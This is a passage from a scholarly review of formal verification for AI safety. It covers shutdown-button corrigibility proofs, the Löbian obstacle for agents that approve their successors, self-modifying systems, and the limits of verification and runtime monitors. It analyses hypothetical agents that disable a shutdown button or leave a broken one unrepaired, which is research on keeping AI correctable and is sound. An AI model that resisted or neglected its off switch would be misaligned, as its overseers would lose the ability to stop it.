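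*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) claims to achieve all five. Its agent adds up five weighted scores, which reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are meant to keep success at the task from making up for a safety failure. Nayebi proves that the agent always waits in a one-round version of the off-switch game. Because waiting itself earns points, the agent would still wait if it had Carey's sign error about what people want, or if the human made mistakes.

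Nayebi's theorem is less surprising than the one in *The Off-Switch Game*, because Nayebi's agent waits for its largest reward, while the robot in the game waits because of what it believes about the human. A person has to approve everything Nayebi's agent does, and Carey had already observed that constant deference defeats the purpose of giving an AI autonomy. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, so the person has to judge well which actions to approve.

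Nayebi's score for keeping the off switch usable contains a slip. He counts the switch as working if the world ends up in an "agent-off" state when the agent waits and the human chooses "off". But he defines the agent-off states to include every state that can result from those two choices. If someone has cut the wires and the robot keeps running, the resulting state still counts as "off". So the switch always counts as working, and the score is always zero. A separate definition of "off" would fix this, but as printed, the theorem's claim about preserving the switch is true of any agent.

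His theorem about many rounds has a more serious limitation. It allows for small errors in the agent's scores and planning, and bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. One condition is that each safety margin must exceed

2 × M × γ/(1 − γ)

where γ is how much the agent values the next round relative to this one, and M is at least the sum of the first four weights. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight. Since the fourth weight is the smallest of the four, M is more than four times as large as it. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, which means γ is below 1/9.

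The theorem covers only agents that care less than a ninth as much about each round as about the one before. Even for them, the bound multiplies any error by a factor that exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. This gives very little assurance about agents that make long plans, the kind people worry about, so the theory seems to need more work. Nayebi regards the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, and suggests ways to estimate the five scores on today's language models, such as checking factual claims against retrieved documents.

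Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences instead of rewarding it for waiting. He would train agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, where length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. For any given length, such an agent prefers doing its task well to doing it badly, but it has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. In 2025 he proved that, under some further conditions, an agent like this maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

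With the numbers used earlier, leaving the button alone gives 2 if the run is short and 10 if it is long. Disabling the button lowers these to 1 and 9, so the agent leaves it alone however likely a press is. Thornley has removed the need for a correction term, but the agent still won't accept a loss to keep its button working. If repairing a faulty button lowers the result by 0.1, the agent compares 1.9 with 2 and 9.9 with 10, and doesn't repair it.

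Whether this matters depends on what the designer requires. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem doesn't require the agent to make repairs, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* leaves repairs outside its scope. The latter also drops the requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, since it may be good for an agent to encourage people to shut it down when it would otherwise cause a catastrophe. Researchers still haven't settled on a list of requirements, more than ten years after the first one appeared.

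### Evidence that a model improved a design

Everitt and colleagues listed several studies that had used causal influence diagrams by 2021, on subjects such as reward tampering and interrupting an agent while it learns. These research papers show that other researchers found the diagrams useful, which is only a little more than Dewey could report about AIXI. Thornley and colleagues have gone further by training agents along the lines of his proposal, though in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids that an agent moves around.

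Testing the recommender could provide stronger evidence. A company could train one system on actual clicks and another on the clicks predicted for the original user, and measure people's opinions before and after they used each. It would also need a third group who saw posts in random order, because opinions drift anyway. If the first system shifted opinions much more than the second, the problem shown in the diagram would be real and the redesign would reduce it. If both shifted opinions equally, side effects would matter more than incentives and the redesign would have achieved little. The company would also want to measure how many clicks it lost, since a safer design helps users only if it is adopted.

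For shutdown buttons, experimenters could train agents with and without the indifference correction, and occasionally let them disable a button or repair a broken one for a small penalty. The 2015 model predicts that an agent with the correction will do neither. Most engineers would think to test whether an agent disables its button, but fewer would test whether it repairs one, because an agent that ignores a broken button looks normal until somebody presses it. If a developer added the repair test because of the model, and the test caught a fault in a system about to be released, that would be the kind of case Dewey was looking for.

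## Models of agents that must verify their successors

The 2015 list of requirements for an agent with a shutdown button includes building only agents that also obey the button. To meet this requirement, the agent has to check the agents it builds, whereas people did the checking in all the earlier examples. Checking is hardest when the new agent is smarter than its builder.

### Approving a design without knowing its moves

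The Vingean principle is that an agent designing another agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. MIRI's *New report*, which announces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, illustrates the principle with Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, or they could have beaten him themselves, but they had good reason to expect strong play because they knew how the program searched the game tree.

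The principle limits how a builder in a formal model can reason about its successor. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, a fuller copy of Yudkowsky's entry, the builder should mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "every action the successor takes will be safe". It can't rely on knowing a specific action in advance, such as a left turn at the third step.

Fallenstein and Soares argued that the usual model of an agent, which maximises expected utility, does not reflect this limit, so they used formal logic instead. A mathematician can accept a theorem that a computer has proved without following the search that found the proof, so logic gives a precise example of justified confidence in another agent's reasoning. They doubted that real agents would act only on proofs, but considered logic the best available formal model of abstract reasoning and hoped that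 some of the lessons would apply to real agents.

### A suggester and a verifier

*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes an agent with two parts. The suggester is sophisticated code that nobody has to trust. Given the situation, it outputs a command and a proof that the command is no worse than a default. The verifier is a simple program that checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the agent carries out the command. Otherwise, it carries out the default.

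Suppose the default is to stand still, which scores 5. If the suggester proposes a route and proves that it scores at least 8, the agent takes the route. If it proposes a route that would score 20 but the proof has a gap, the agent stands still. A bad suggester can therefore keep the agent standing still, but can't make it do worse than that as long as the proofs describe the world correctly. The design resembles the gate between the neural network and the robot's motors, except that the verifier here checks a new proof for every command.

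Kumar and Fallenstein placed their agent in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. They wanted it to be able to turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same design, where "safe" might mean that it never lets a certain robot be destroyed. If the default is safe, the agent could try to justify its successor like this:

1. Apart from the default, the successor will take only actions that it has proved to be safe.
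2. Whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The first step follows from the verifier's code, but the second step is a problem. The argument satisfies the Vingean principle, since it does not specify which actions the successor will take.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be the formal system in which both agents write their proofs, and assume that T includes ordinary arithmetic. The second step requires T to prove, for every statement φ about the safety of an action, "if T proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only for those φ that it can already prove.

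The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an extra axiom, and call the new system T′. T′ proves that T does not prove φ.
3. T fails to prove φ exactly when "φ is false" doesn't contradict T, which is the same as T′ being consistent. So T′ has proved its own consistency.
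4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent.
5. So "φ is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

If T could make this promise for every φ, it could therefore prove every φ, including false ones. A consistent system can't do that.

Suppose φ is "driving through the gate is safe". The builder can prove that its successor would be right about the gate only if the builder can already prove that the gate is safe. It would have to check every action that the successor might approve, which the Vingean principle rules out. If the gate is dangerous and T proves only truths, the successor will never find a proof that the gate is safe, but the builder can't prove that the successor will never find one.

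*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes an endless chain of agents that reason in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Each agent can quit for a score of 0, explode for −10, or collect a reward and hand over to the next agent, whose score it adds to its own. The rewards are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so the first agent scores 2 if every agent continues. Each agent goes through a list of statements of the form "this action scores at least this much", starting with the highest scores, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

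Suppose the second agent first looks for a proof that exploding scores at least 3. Exploding scores −10, so there is no such proof unless arithmetic is inconsistent, in which case everything is provable. The second agent will therefore not explode. But the first agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so it can't rule out an explosion, which would leave it with 1 − 10 = −9. It can prove that quitting scores 0, so it quits.

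The chain continues if each agent first looks for a proof that continuing scores at least some threshold set below an endless chain's score. If arithmetic proved that everyone continues, every agent would find the proof it looks for first, and everyone would continue. Arithmetic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that everyone continues. The program as printed never returns a score for an endless chain, so the argument needs a separate rule that the score is the sum of the payoffs. This trust fails if any agent has to look for a proof about exploding before it looks for the right one about continuing.

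### Partial solutions and what they cost

The easiest solution is to keep the proof checker unchanged. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install updates. The system could accept an update only if there is a proof that the new version is safe until the next update, and if the update mechanism, including the proof checker, is the same as before. A program can confirm the second condition by comparing the code. Engineers then have to show only once that the checker is sound, but no update can improve the checker.

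The theorem prover Milawa is less strict. It allows a new version to replace its entire proof checker, given a proof that the new checker accepts only statements that the old one could already prove. The new checker might accept long proofs more easily.

Kumar and Fallenstein also describe descending trust, in which each agent uses a weaker system than its builder. T₁₀₀ can prove that whatever T₉₉ proves is true, T₉₉ can prove the same of T₉₈, and so on. No system has to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. But the successors, which are supposed to be smarter, reason in ever weaker systems, and after a hundred generations there is no weaker system left to use.

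Model polymorphism replaces the number 100 with a variable, t. It relies on strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach by combining smaller sets in the usual ways. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't prove that even one exists. Every version of the operating system has to meet the same requirement, a proof that, for every t, if there are t nested cardinals of this kind, the version is safe for t updates.

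Suppose we want to show that the first version is safe for three updates. We assume three nested cardinals, which lets us trust proofs that assume two. Any update the first version accepts comes with a proof that two cardinals are enough for two further updates. So the accepted version is safe for two more updates, and the first version is safe for three. Each generation needs one fewer cardinal and has one fewer update to cover, so the requirement never gets weaker.

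Trusting the first version for any number of updates requires assuming that there are nested sequences of every finite length. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the existence of a still larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, would be enough. They add that set theorists do make this assumption, though an engineer may find it odd for a file's safety to depend on it.

*A simple model of the Löbstacle* also warns that weaker forms of self-trust can lead to endless procrastination. Suppose a button has to be pressed once, at any time, and each agent is certain that its successor will make sure it gets pressed. Waiting carries no penalty, so every agent waits, and nobody ever presses the button.

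### What Fallenstein and Kumar mechanised

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to try these ideas in software because theory alone might mislead researchers about where the engineering difficulties were. They used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). They called HOL4's logic "outer HOL" and a mathematical description of that logic, written within it, "inner HOL".

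Kumar and others had already proved that anything provable in inner HOL is true in all of its models, the interpretations of its symbols that make its axioms true. But a symbol in inner HOL might not mean the same thing as its counterpart outside. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code that take a statement, build a model in which the inner copy has the same meaning as the original, and prove that the two match. This gives the theorem "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true", assuming that a large enough inaccessible cardinal exists.

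For example, φ could be "0 is not one more than any natural number", which is true. The code also works for "1 is not one more than any natural number", which is false, and the theorem then implies that inner HOL can't prove it. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the outer proof assumes a cardinal that the inner proofs may not.

They then extended the method to model polymorphism, so that a proof about one version of a system can rely on proofs about later versions. They left the task of building a self-modifying system for later. MIRI reports that the work ran into difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types.

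By 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had a formal description of Botworld, a simulated world whose rules they knew completely, and a design for the suggester-verifier agent, but only part of a proof that the agent was correct. The suggester's proofs had to include a copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism, and their 2015 code slowed down disproportionately as the number of definitions grew. They thought a finished agent was possible with about four person-years of work, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it needed.

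They also wrote in their slides that "Proofs are premature: specifications for AI still unclear", but they thought formal methods could already help with reasoning about successors. That exception seems reasonable, because "safe" in the 2015 theorem can stand for almost any property. Researchers could study whether trust passes from one version to the next without first deciding what an AI system should do. For the same reason, a finished Botworld agent would not have helped them decide which property to require.

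### Agents that reason with probabilities

People routinely run programs without a proof that arithmetic is consistent. Suppose the first agent in the chain also acts without such a proof, and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that arithmetic is inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, the second agent won't explode and continuing scores at least 1. If it isn't, continuing scores −9. The expected score of continuing is therefore at least 0.999 − 0.009 = 0.99, so the agent no longer quits.

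The agent may still need a lot of confidence, because the rewards halve at each step while an explosion always subtracts 10. If the eleventh agent expects the next one to quit, it gains 1/1,024 by continuing, so it should continue only if it thinks the chance of inconsistency is below about one in 10,000. Using probability replaces an absolute barrier with a confidence threshold, and an agent that makes many small changes to itself would have to be very sure each time.

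Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong didn't show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors, and they try to show this. Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it came to do it. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that produces the same outward behavior and the same score without it. So the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has worked out all its later actions in advance, which is unrealistic according to the Vingean principle.

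In Demski and colleagues' second theorem, the agent chooses each action as it comes up. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it chooses red the other time is above two-thirds, it does better to choose red now, even though green twice would pay more. The theorem assumes that the agent never fails in this way. Demski and colleagues admit that their result depends too heavily on this assumption, and they call their results sketches.

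Part of the problem may remain for agents that don't use proofs. Kumar and Fallenstein wrote that formal logic "seems to generalise" as a model of abstract reasoning, though their slides give no example of an agent without proofs that gets stuck. Procrastination seems more likely to remain, because agents can put off pressing the button forever if each is certain that its successors will press it, and a probability of 1 would serve as well as a proof. But even a small penalty for waiting would lead each agent to press the button immediately.

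*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* instead leaves the logic unchanged. It argues that any agent that acts on its proofs already believes its logic is reliable, even though it can't prove this, and that the agent can avoid the obstacle by extending the same belief to another agent's proofs. A critic replied that the agent would then trust agents that use the logic alone, but not agents that also hold the extra belief, so it still couldn't trust an agent like itself. The critic also asked what the new agent would do differently, and the defender answered that its reasoning would not change. The proposal works for an assistant that only provides proofs for the agent to use, but it doesn't yet explain how to approve a successor that will approve successors of its own.

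Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that require proof before trusting a successor. Nobody has shown that it is an obstacle for other agents, but there is no satisfying theorem showing that those agents can trust their successors while respecting the Vingean principle.

### Keeping one part fixed

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* agreed that the obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but preferred research on systems with a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes a similar design for self-modifying programs, in which a small trusted gate checks the evidence for each change before the change takes effect. A person, a search procedure or a language model proposes the change and supplies the evidence. Amin argues that this has become practical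 because proof checkers now work at scale and language models can write both the changes and the proofs.

Her main example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs the one below, and a program at the bottom can request changes to the rules the level above uses to run it. The gate requires a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that everything that worked before will still give the same result. It accepts a rule that treats a number at the start of a list as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because the old results would change and the required proof is therefore impossible.

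A change can even alter the gate's own rules if it passes the gate one level up. But Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the proofs, is independent of the tower, so the tower never has to prove that the kernel is reliable. Much more of Amin's system can change than of the operating system with a frozen update mechanism. Her requirement suits a programming language, where old programs should keep working. It would suit an AI agent less well, since an improvement is often meant to make the agent behave differently in situations it already handles. Amin lists the theory of repeated self-trust among her open questions.

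Developers can also do without proofs. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a self-improving system in which AI agents improve together with the evaluators that score them. At set points, a new evaluator can replace the old one if it does better on trusted examples with known answers. Scientific papers written by the system's agents were accepted at about 1.8 times the rate of papers by earlier self-improving agents, though AI agents also did the judging. The trusted examples serve the same purpose as Lean's kernel in Amin's tower, but they cover only the cases that somebody collected.

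## Whether a proof about the model holds for the built system

Lean can check a change to Amin's tower of interpreters because the whole tower has a formal definition, which a warehouse robot lacks. The proof about the robot's stop button covers only a table with four states, while the robot has wheels, wiring and a lot of code. To apply the proof to the robot, someone must first show how the robot's behavior relates to the table.

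### Refinement

The strongest such relation in common use is refinement. An engineer first decides how to describe the real system in the model's terms, for instance by counting the robot as "halted" when its wheel speed is zero and treating half a second as one step. The robot refines the table if the table allows every sequence of states that the robot can produce, described this way. The robot need not be able to produce every sequence the table allows.

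Once a refinement proof shows that the table allows every sequence the robot can produce, G(pressed → X halted) holds for the robot too, because the model checker showed that it is true of every sequence the table allows. The same is true of every "never" property, and of "eventually" properties if the real system can't get stuck partway through a sequence. If the motors need two steps to brake, the robot can still be moving one step after a press, which the table forbids. The refinement proof then fails, and the engineer learns which assumption to fix.

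A property about what remains possible may hold in the model but not in the built system. In the model of the gated robot, the robot can always start moving again once the person lets go of the button. If the built robot's network always proposes halting, the robot still refines the model, because it produces only allowed sequences, but it can no longer move.

Secrecy can fail in the same way, with worse results. Suppose a model has a status light that may be red or green at any step, so watching it reveals nothing about a stored password. A programmer makes the real light turn red for each 1 in the password and green for each 0. This is a correct refinement because the model allowed every sequence of colours, but the light now reveals the password. An engineer who needs secrecy has to prove it again for the detailed system or use a stricter relation than refinement.

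### Small errors over many steps

For physical equipment, engineers may know only that the model's probabilities are close to the real ones. Total variation distance measures how close they are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the model robot always halts after a press and the real one halts 99.9% of the time, the distance for that step is 0.001.

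Suppose the distance is at most ε at every step, whatever has happened so far. Imagine running the model and the system side by side, with their random choices matched as closely as possible. Each time, they take the same step with probability at least 1 − ε, so they are still together after T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. A property that is certain in the model can fail in the system only if the two have separated. The probability that it fails within T steps is therefore at most

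1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the failure probability can reach about 63%, so a property that is certain in the model is guaranteed with a probability of only 37% in the system. Keeping the failure probability below 1% over the same 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000. For a system that takes one step per second for ten years, the same limit requires an ε of about 3 in 100 billion.

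A robot reaches this worst case if someone presses its button at every step and its brakes have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each time. Many systems do better, because a lot of modelling errors are harmless. Designers can also build in redundancy. A second brake that failed just as rarely, and independently of the first, would cut the robot's chance of failure over 1,000 steps from 63% to 0.1%.

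The bound requires the model's error to stay within ε in every state the system reaches, but engineers can measure the error only in states they have tested. This matters most when an agent uses the model to choose where to go. Suppose a delivery robot compares 1,000 routes. The model is exact for 999 of them, and the best of these is worth 10. The last route crosses an icy ramp that the model treats as dry, so its predicted value is 12, although its true value is −50. The model's average error over all the routes is only 0.062. Yet a robot that takes the route with the highest predicted value crosses the ramp on every trip, whereas choosing routes at random would lead it there once in a thousand trips on average.

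A weaker planner that considered only ten random routes per trip would cross the ramp on 1% of trips. Better search therefore makes the same modelling error more dangerous. Errors that undervalue a route don't compensate, because the planner avoids that route. This is a reason to be cautious about a model that has worked well with weak agents.

### What happened to verified software

A proof about a model should carry over to the built system most easily when that system is software, because programmers can describe a computer far more exactly than an icy ramp. The developers of the seL4 kernel proved that its C code refines an abstract specification, and later extended the proof to machine code on some processors. They state that the proof depends on the hardware working as described, on some start-up code and hand-written assembly code being correct, and on devices with direct access to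 memory not overwriting the kernel.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program allows. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) cites a test of 11 compilers that found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were outside what the proof covered, for instance in unverified code that processed the source program before the verified part did.

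Their own study covered three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and must keep them consistent when servers crash or messages go missing. The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the programs with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in pieces |
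| Specifications | 2 | A server that carries out the same request twice still passes |
| Verification tools | 3 | Any program passes if the prover crashes |
| The protocols for keeping copies consistent | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code made servers crash or hang. Others corrupted data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the program sent its messages by a method that can drop or repeat them. An old update could therefore arrive a second time and overwrite a newer one.

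One of the 11 involved code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program. When a server recovers from a crash, another server lists the entries the recovering server missed, using a function that calls itself once per entry. The proof about this function did not account for memory use, and if the recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and the helping server crashed.

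Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is impressive because they spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for them. In a sample of one year's bug reports from four unverified systems, they found 12, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. But they suggest that proof helps because a verified part can fail to do what the developers proved only if a programmer makes a mistake and a matching fault in the specification or the verifier hides it.

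Three prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. The proofs held for the parts they covered, and the bugs appeared where those parts met everything else. The linking code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, so testers know where to look. The researchers built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. In the satellite study, the component that turned measurements into beliefs also sat between the verified program and its surroundings. A robot's surroundings also include ramps and people, and testing how it handles them is much harder to do thoroughly than testing a few hundred lines of code.

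A proof about a design guarantees less about the built system than a proof about the code does. The core of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes faults in programs based on the protocol. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a reason to stress the faults, but it credits the specification with preventing far more bugs than remain.

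In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, Chlipala proposes extending proofs across most of a system's internal boundaries. If a single proof covers a program and the processor it runs on, the final theorem mentions only inputs and outputs. A serious mistake in the description of the processor's instructions would then make the proof impossible to complete. Chlipala also argues that even a modest theorem can rule out common attacks. For example, if an attacker can overwrite a route-finding program's memory, no one can prove that the program returns only places on the map, let alone the shortest route.

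The outermost description still has to match reality. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, made public in 2018, exploited processors that carry out instructions early, before knowing whether they are needed. These instructions leave traces in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can recover secrets by timing later operations. A model without timing can't represent the leak, so a proof of secrecy in that model would miss it. Chlipala proposes adding time to the model and covering hardware and software together.

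In 2018 Toby Murray and Paul van Oorschot asked what users gain from such proofs after accounting for the side effects. Developers may change a program to make it easier to verify, and the proof's assumptions may restrict how people can use it. A customer who turns on a feature that the proof excluded loses the guarantee, even though they have the same program as everyone else.

### Changes after the proof

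Everything so far assumes that the system does not change after verification. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, studied agents that change afterwards by learning. Her example has a lander and two rovers on another planet. The far rover collects samples and passes them to the second rover, which takes them to the lander. Each machine follows a plan with a finite number of states. A model checker confirmed that, under the combined plan, the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth, and that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives something.

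If the transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, nobody has to recheck the plan's properties. Gordon counts a property as true of a plan if it holds for every infinite sequence of actions the plan allows. Deleting an action can only remove sequences, so the new plan is a refinement of the old one. A change that allows new sequences can break a property. For example, if the lander learned to transmit whenever it was idle, it might start transmitting during a delivery. For such changes, Gordon developed algorithms that recheck only what the change affects. In her tests, one was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan.

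Deleting an action can leave the plan stuck even when it preserves a property. Suppose the receiver breaks instead, and the lander deletes "receive". In the old plan, every endless sequence with a delivery from the far rover also had the lander receiving something later. The deletion removes all of those sequences, so the second property now holds only because no endless sequence contains such a delivery. After the far rover delivers, the machines eventually run out of permitted actions. An engineer who relied on the preserved property would also need to check that the plan can't get stuck.

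Gordon points out that a sensible local change can cause trouble far away. In her account, AT&T connected its generators to New York's overloaded power grid in 1991 to help, then lost power itself. Its communications network failed, and air travel stopped across the country. People made that change by hand, but she expected software to make more such changes in the future.

Unlike deleting an action, further training of a neural network can change many weights at once and produce new behavior in any situation. Developers can either verify the new network from scratch or prove something that doesn't depend on the network. The proof about the gate in front of the robot's motors doesn't depend on the network, so it also covers every retrained version.

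### Checking the model while the system runs

The world can also change while the program stays the same. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, uses a verified model of a machine and its surroundings to generate a monitor. The monitor compares each set of sensor readings with the previous one and checks whether the model allows the change. If it doesn't, the machine switches to a fallback action, such as braking. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the model's safety result applies to the real machine as long as its behavior passes the checks.

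A monitor based on the four-state table would be of little use, because it would detect bad brakes only when the robot kept moving after a button press, and by then the robot would already have broken the property. A more detailed model could include speed and grip, so that the monitor could detect the wheels slipping before anyone presses the button. ModelPlex can also check whether the machine would remain safe until the next reading despite a limited disturbance.

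The fallback has to work in conditions that the model does not describe. Braking hard, for example, can make a car skid on ice. A monitor also cannot detect a change that none of its sensors measure. These limits are serious for an AI system that affects what people believe or decide, because it may have no sensors for those effects and no action that is always safe.

### What neural-network verifiers can handle

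Proving that a gated robot does useful work requires a claim about its network. Many verifiers try to prove such claims by calculating a range that each output must stay within for a whole set of inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, and the second layer adds the results.

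- The sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2. A verifier that treats them as unrelated concludes that the output lies between −4 and 4.
- The output is really (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. A verifier that keeps track of the original inputs finds the exact range, −2 to 2.

Only the second verifier can prove that the output never exceeds 3. The first verifier's result is correct but doesn't settle the question. In larger networks, even careful methods produce ranges too wide to prove the property, so a verifier divides the inputs into smaller sets and tries again on each. In the worst case, the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify memory as another practical limit and spread the calculation over two processors to ease that limit.

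An annual competition shows what the best tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. Most sets concern local robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same label to every input close to a given one.

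| Network | Parameters | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten properties of the turns it advises |
| Sentence classifier for chatbots | 4,000 | A whole region of encoded sentences gets the same label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

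The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. That is a high success rate, but the organisers limited the time for each problem, and the people who proposed the problems chose them to suit current tools. Only 18 of the problems concern the network with 138 million parameters. The transformers share the basic architecture of modern language models but have just two or three layers, because their designers shrank them to make verification easier.

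The sentence classifier shows that such a proof may cover little of a system. One version identifies questions about whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first converts each sentence and several rephrasings of it into points, each a list of numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that every point in the smallest box containing them gets the right label. Nobody verifies the language model itself, and a rephrasing that nobody collected could fall outside the box.

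The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues record at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. Many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic, so rounding on a real computer can change an answer close to the boundary. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, though two researchers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. If AI can write verifiers this quickly, people will need an independent way to check the results. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

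Some researchers have started trying to verify language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 would still predict the same next token (a word or piece of a word) after small changes to the numbers it works with. The method measures one error term empirically and doubles it for safety, so the result is not a strict proof. Even a strict proof would cover only tiny changes near particular inputs, whereas people want to know how a model responds to any request.

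There are too many possible requests to check each one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers may have to try every one. Avoiding this requires a compact description of the inputs that matter and a method that can reason about all of them at once. A formal grammar can describe valid commands to a robot, but nobody has a comparable description of every way to ask for help with a crime.

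### What would settle the question

A useful test would start with a limited job, such as managing the reserve of a small electrical grid. Developers would publish the property, the world model and all their assumptions in advance. They would then train a series of increasingly capable agents to do well in the model, let them run real equipment, and count how often the equipment did something impossible in the model.

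They would need about 300,000 independent steps without a mismatch to be 95% confident that such mismatches occur on fewer than one step in 100,000. The earlier bound requires roughly that rate to keep the risk at 1% over 1,000 steps. The agents would also have to choose the states themselves, because a sample of ordinary operation could miss the icy ramp. Unless the proof covered every possible network, the developers would have to repeat the test after each round of training.

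The test for claims about the network itself would be a proof about a language model that people use. The proof would have to cover a realistic range of requests and establish a property that matters to users, and a small independent program would have to be able to check it. Developers would also need to be able to produce a new proof after retraining at a cost they were willing to pay.

Whether the failures shared a few causes would matter more than how many there were. Most of the 16 bugs in the verified distributed systems came from a small part of the code that testers could examine. If more capable agents kept failing because of a few known assumptions, engineers could repair those assumptions and expect later proofs to hold for the built systems more often. But better provers would not solve the problem if each new agent violated an assumption that nobody had thought to write down.

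## Whether trained AI systems resemble the modelled agents

In these models, the modeller specifies the agent's beliefs, utility function and way of planning. A trained network has billions of weights, and nobody wrote down what it believes or aims at. Dewey doubted that axioms about ideal reasoning would describe working systems well, and the same doubt applies to theorems about what a reward maximiser would do.

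Every policy is optimal for some utility function, so finding one that fits a system's behavior is not enough to show that the system resembles the modelled agents. Applying a theorem about maximisers to the system requires evidence that its beliefs and goals stay the same across situations, so that knowing them helps predict what it will do in a new one.

### World models inside capable agents

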